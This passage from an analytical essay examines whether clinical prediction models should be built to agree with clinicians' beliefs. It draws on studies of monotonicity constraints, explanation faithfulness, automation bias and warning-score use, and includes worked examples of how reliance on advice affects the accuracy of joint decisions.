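In the knee study, by contrast, the data should override expert belief. A radiologist's grade describes visible damage, while the network predicts pain, so a developer who wants to explain pain should not force the network to match the grades. The study had thousands of X-rays, and its patients were varied enough for the network to learn from groups that older research had neglected. Pain scores are subjective, but the patient is the best available source. Even when radiologists agree on a grade, their agreement shows only that they apply the same scale, and the scale explains little of the pain. A low grade can also keep someone in pain from getting treatment. The study's main weakness is that it did not test the network on patients from elsewhere, since the test and training patients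 came from the same research project. The results justify trusting the network over the grades as a measure of painful damage, but not using it to select patients for surgery, because nobody has shown that the additional patients it would select benefit from an operation.

### Should the prediction decide?

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued from the 1950s onward that people should nearly always follow a good formula. He allowed an exception for what became known as the broken-leg case. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl report in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula identified too many exceptions, and that their changes did more harm than good.

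*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg et al., 2015) makes a related argument about policy, using the example of hip and knee replacements for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so a patient who will soon die of something else gets the pain of surgery and little of the benefit. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after the operation. Choosing whom to operate on therefore requires a good prediction of death. The operation has little influence on deaths after the first month, so the problem with the asthma rule hardly arises.

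Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and their colleagues argue against using an ordinary prediction to choose a treatment that changes the predicted outcome. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) argues that cancer models are accurate only under past treatment policy, and that doctors who use them to change that policy may do more harm than good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) extends the argument beyond medicine and argues that developers should judge a predictive system by its effect on decisions and outcomes.

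These positions conflict less than they seem to. Meehl's evidence compares clinicians and formulas predicting the same outcome, and the formulas usually predict better. The critics' examples are about decisions that change the outcome, where a better prediction can lead to a worse choice. Neither position supports letting doctors overrule a model whenever its advice feels wrong. If a doctor objects that intensive care explains the low risk predicted for patients with asthma, others can check that reason, and if it is right, a developer can correct the model for all of those patients. A doctor who has only a bad feeling may also be right, as the neonatal nurses were, but the hospital can only find out by recording such judgments and comparing them with patients' outcomes.

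## Does agreement with clinicians earn trust, and is the trust deserved?

Developers who build clinicians' judgment into a model often hope that clinicians will trust the model more and therefore use it. Researchers have tested this with four measures. Stated willingness is whether clinicians say they would use the model. Reliance is how far their decisions follow it. The accuracy of the joint decision is how often clinicians are right after seeing the model's advice. Patient outcomes show whether patients are healthier as a result.

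An improvement in one measure doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 patients:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 65 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 10 |

Alone, the doctor is right for 75 patients and the model for 80, and they disagree on 25. Suppose the doctor then sees the model's answers and switches to them for 15 of those 25. The same amount of reliance can raise or lower the doctor's accuracy. If the model was right for all 15, the doctor ends up right for 90 patients. If the 15 include all 10 disagreements in which the doctor was first right, the doctor ends up right for only 70.

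### Rules for dementia screening

The most direct evidence that agreement increases clinicians' willingness to use a model comes from *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997). They trained a program to write short lists of if-then rules for recognizing mild dementia from age, sex, education and the answers to two short memory tests. One list classified people as normal if they had more than five years of schooling and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. It also treated being over 86 as a sign of being normal.

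The researchers then added monotonicity constraints, so that the program could no longer use a wrong answer or greater age as a sign of health. They repeated the training 50 times, each time with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. For the survey, two neurologists rated 16 lists of each kind, in random order, on how willing they would be to follow them, from 0 to 10:

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
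|---|---|---|
| Correct on test patients | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions in the wrong direction | 2.13 | 0 |
| Willingness, neurologist on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Willingness, independent neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat the rule lists as the sample, so they show a consistent preference in these two doctors and can't establish whether neurologists in general share it. One of the two had worked on the project for about a year and knew it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The other knew nothing about its aims and was still unwilling to use most of the constrained lists.

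That reluctance may have been reasonable. One constrained list ends with a rule that classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal. The rule treats more education as a sign of normality, as the researchers required, but it would apply even to someone who had failed every question.

The constraints did not affect accuracy, as one would expect under underspecification, where many different models perform equally well on the same data. Pazzani and colleagues recognized this problem well before the term was common, citing a search that found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 training examples. When they reversed every constraint, accuracy fell only to 88.1%, so a model can have many effects backward and still score fairly well.

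*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) added a second task, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. The study's summary gives no ratings, so it is unclear how much more willing they were. This study and the earlier one measured experts' stated willingness and the accuracy of the rules alone, but neither tested whether doctors would diagnose more accurately with the rules.

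The closest thing to a replication is a study of baseball salaries. Pazzani and Bay (1999), in *The Independent Sign Bias*, asked 47 students who knew the game how willing they would be to use various equations to estimate players' salaries. An ordinary regression had given negative weights to batting average, doubles and triples, so a player who hit more doubles had a lower predicted salary if all else was equal. A constrained version gave each feature the sign it has when it is the only predictor. Pazzani, in *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, reports that the students were more willing to use the constrained equations, which predicted salaries about as well.

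But some of the signs that look wrong may be right. Batting average is hits divided by times at bat. Of two players with the same number of hits, the one with the higher average has batted less often, perhaps because he played in fewer games, so he could plausibly earn less. People who reject the negative weight are thinking of batting average on its own, much as clinicians may think of cancer stage without holding treatment fixed. Their willingness to use an equation can therefore depend on a misunderstanding. On house prices, one of the six data sets that Pazzani and Bay tested, the constraint raised the prediction error from 23.7 to 27.6.

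Clinicians in the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues also showed no such preference, choosing the constrained model only 47.7% of the time. The difference may arise because the neurologists could read each odd condition in plain words, whereas a reversed effect was hard to spot in the prostate study's bar charts. Agreement may increase willingness only when clinicians can see it.

### Explanations that look right

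Many models are too complex to understand directly, so clinicians have to judge them by an explanation, such as a highlighted region on an X-ray. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model relies on, and aligned if it matches what an expert would look at. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether doctors care more that an explanation highlights the relevant area or that it is faithful to the model. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend several imaginary models for distinguishing pneumonia from a collapsed lung, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each model's explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area, and came with a score indicating that it was either very faithful or hardly faithful.

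The doctors' willingness to recommend a model depended on whether the highlighted region matched their knowledge, not on the faithfulness score. The students tended to go by the score, although not all of their results were statistically significant. When the researchers taught the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, the students also began to judge models by whether the highlighted region matched what they knew. Knowing the subject therefore seems to be enough to make people judge models this way, which counts against the possibility that the doctors did so simply because the score was unfamiliar.

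The habit is partly sound. If a faithful explanation shows that a model relies on an irrelevant part of the X-ray, a doctor should reject the model, however accurate it was on old records. An unfaithful explanation that looks right is dangerous, because the model may be working quite differently. Monotonicity constraints have an advantage here because they change the model itself, and a developer can check by calculation that the model obeys them.

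Some clinicians recognize the danger of misplaced trust. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians tried a prototype that recommends ventilator settings. They unanimously rejected explanations in the form of simple rules, which one physician described as "false security", because the rules only approximated the model and inexperienced staff might learn them as medical facts.

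Clinicians do not always trust a model more when its reasoning resembles theirs. In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020), ten clinicians reviewed 16 cases, and 71% of their responses resembled the model's explanation. Yet clinicians who saw the explanation trusted the predictions no more than matched colleagues who saw only the predictions (p = 0.82). With ten clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

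Explanations can also increase trust in wrong predictions. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) describes a study of six radiologists who used a model to judge lung nodules. When the model was right, they were fairly confident in it with or without an explanation. When it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation, and they were more willing to accept the error. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) warn that a lack of transparency may encourage clinicians to defer too readily to a model. The radiologists' responses suggest that explanations can have the same effect, though six people are too few to show how often.

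### What wrong advice does to decisions

To measure a model's influence on doctors, researchers need to know what each doctor would have decided without it. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) proposes comparing how often users agree with a model when it is right and when it is wrong. If they agree less often with its wrong predictions, the researchers consider their trust reasonably well calibrated. The doctor in the opening example would pass this test while ignoring the model completely, because the doctor's own answers would match 65 of the model's 80 correct answers (81%) and 10 of its 20 wrong ones (50%).

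Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used such a baseline. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician judged some cases alone, some with a normal model's predictions and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the predictions.

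| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without advice was 73.0%. Explanations that should have exposed the biased models recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The doctors Han and colleagues surveyed had been unwilling to recommend models with irrelevant explanations, but clinicians may be much worse at acting on such a warning while diagnosing a patient.

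The harm from biased advice was also much larger than the benefit from good advice. If these figures held in practice, advice would lower accuracy overall once the bias affected more than about a fifth of cases without explanations, or about a third with them.

Wrong advice has a large effect in cancer screening too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The right and wrong suggestions were attached to different mammograms, so harder images could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

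Greater trust can even accompany lower accuracy. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian et al., 2025) reports an online breast cancer experiment with 28 health professionals. When the system displayed high confidence in its answers, participants trusted it more but relied on it too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer to decide.

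None of these experiments tested a model built to agree with clinicians. They do show that trust helps only if the advice is good enough to deserve it, however developers earn that trust.

### What users of warning systems say

For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), Blythe, Naicker and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. Both hospitals use a warning score that combines vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Using the score to validate clinical intuition was one of the six main themes in the interviews. The doctors also said they gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to the score.

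When the clinicians thought a score was misleading, they could often say why. For example, some patients with chronic lung disease always have low oxygen levels, and low blood pressure may be expected for several hours in a patient being treated for septic shock. The score's display left out the diagnoses, medications and earlier readings that clinicians needed to recognize such cases. These objections are more useful to a developer than a general rating of trust, because the developer can check records to see whether alerts for such patients are usually false.

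The nurses wanted a tool that would support their thinking without dictating what to do. Blythe and colleagues recommend that a system not suggest a diagnosis before a clinician has examined the patient. Otherwise the clinician may look mainly for signs that confirm the suggestion.

A hospital can also make staff rely on a model they don't trust. At the Brisbane hospitals, a nurse must examine any patient whose score passes the alert threshold, even if the nurse doesn't believe the score. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts in 2019, more than its 116,000 admissions. Clinicians complained that having to respond to every alert made care too rigid.

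Clinicians who used a sepsis warning system at Johns Hopkins described it as a partner rather than a substitute for their judgment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry et al., 2022) reports that they came to trust it through experience with it, endorsement by respected colleagues and the freedom to make their own decisions. Agreement with their expectations may have helped, but experience could also lead clinicians to trust a model whose predictions differ from theirs and turn out to be right.

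Interviews cannot show whether patients benefit. Blythe and colleagues cite several reviews that found little evidence of better outcomes from prediction tools in acute care. The CONCERN trial did find evidence of better outcomes, but it did not compare a model that agreed with clinicians to one that didn't.

### Could agreement hide clinicians' mistakes?

The main objection to building clinicians' beliefs into a model is that it will repeat their mistakes and seem to confirm them. A doctor who is wrong about a patient gets the same wrong answer from the model and becomes more confident. Without those beliefs built in, the model's different answer might have made the doctor reconsider. In the intensive care study, for example, clinicians underestimated the danger of high bilirubin, and the penalty for disagreement weakened the rules that could have helped them see it.

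Some ways of measuring trust make this problem worse. In *Machine learning models' assessment*, Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024) calculate a trust rating for heart-risk models from their stability, the precision of their measured performance, and how closely their ranking of important features matches existing clinical evidence. A model that relied on a real risk factor missing from that evidence would get a lower rating. The rating also doesn't measure whether any doctor trusts the model.

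How much the objection matters depends on what doctors do when they disagree with a model. Let $D$ be the doctor's accuracy alone and $M$ the model's. The model alone is right about a share $a$ of patients, and the doctor alone about a share $b$. If the doctor switches to the model's answer for a fraction $s$ of the first group and $t$ of the second, the accuracy of the joint decision is

$$D + sa - tb = D + (s-t)\,a + t\,(M-D)$$

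The two sides are equal because $M = D + a - b$. The term $(s-t)\,a$ is the benefit of telling good advice from bad, and it shrinks when the model disagrees with the doctor less often. The term $t\,(M-D)$ is the benefit of following a more accurate model, even if the doctor is bad at choosing when to follow it.

In the opening example, $a$ is 15% and $b$ is 10%. Suppose a developer makes the model agree with the doctor more often without changing its accuracy, so that $a$ falls to 10% and $b$ to 5%:

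| How the doctor uses the advice | Original model | Model that agrees more |
|---|---|---|
| Usually tells good from bad ($s=0.8$, $t=0.2$) | 85% | 82% |
| Cannot tell ($s=t=0.4$) | 77% | 77% |
| Cannot tell, but trusts the model more ($s=t=0.8$) | 79% | 79% |

A doctor who can tell good advice from bad is less accurate with the model that agrees more. For a doctor who can't, the amount of disagreement doesn't matter, and the new model helps only if agreement leads the doctor to follow it more often. Following it more often raises accuracy from 77% to 79% here because the model is more accurate than the doctor. Extra trust would do harm among patients for whom the model is less accurate than the doctor.

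Agreement with the new model is also weaker evidence that the answer is right, so it gives a doctor less reason to feel reassured. When the doctor and the original model agreed, they were right 87% of the time (65 of 75 patients). The doctor and the new model agree on 85 patients and are right about 70 of them, or 82%.

The usual reply is that developers need not make a model agree with clinicians about everything. The prostate cancer model had constraints on only nine of its 23 features. Such a model can still surprise a doctor by giving more weight to income than to tumor stage, or by giving a seemingly healthy patient a high risk. If outside evidence supports the constrained directions, most of the disagreements that the constraints remove would have been errors. Removing the odd conditions from the dementia rules did not lower accuracy, which fits this reply.

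*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a different kind of task. The researchers asked 36 physician trainees to mark which sentences in 1,300 medical exam questions were relevant. When sentences marked as irrelevant or of low relevance were removed, the trainees and most of the language models tested answered more accurately. But the researchers used only the markings of trainees who had answered correctly, which was less than half of all responses. The result therefore supports agreement with clinicians who are right, and a developer usually doesn't know in advance which clinicians those are. The paper also describes agreement with experts as fundamental to physicians' trust, but the study did not measure trust.

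Supporters of alignment can also argue that a model has to be used to help anyone. That is true, but there is little evidence that agreement leads to use. The independent neurologist's average rating rose from almost zero to 2.38 out of 10, which may not be enough to change what a doctor does. Even without alignment, hospitals can require staff to respond to a score, and clinicians can learn to trust a model by seeing it perform well.

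The objection is strongest against training a model on clinicians' preferences, because this rewards agreement whether or not the clinicians are right. It is weakest when the model only includes a few constraints that outside data support. Existing studies don't settle how well it applies to methods between these two. There is some evidence that agreement increases clinicians' stated willingness to use a model, and stronger evidence that wrong advice makes them less accurate. But no study has tracked clinicians' decisions using two equally accurate models that differed only in how much they agreed with clinicians.

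Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a constrained and an unconstrained model with the same accuracy and randomly assign each clinician to one of them. The clinicians would review past patients whose outcomes are known, recording a decision for each patient before and after seeing the model's advice. The two models would give similar advice for most patients, so the researchers should include many for whom it differs, especially those whom clinicians tend to misjudge, such as men with high-grade prostate cancer and a low PSA. The results would show how often clinicians change their decisions to follow good advice and bad advice from each model. Finding out whether patients do better would still require a trial in hospitals.
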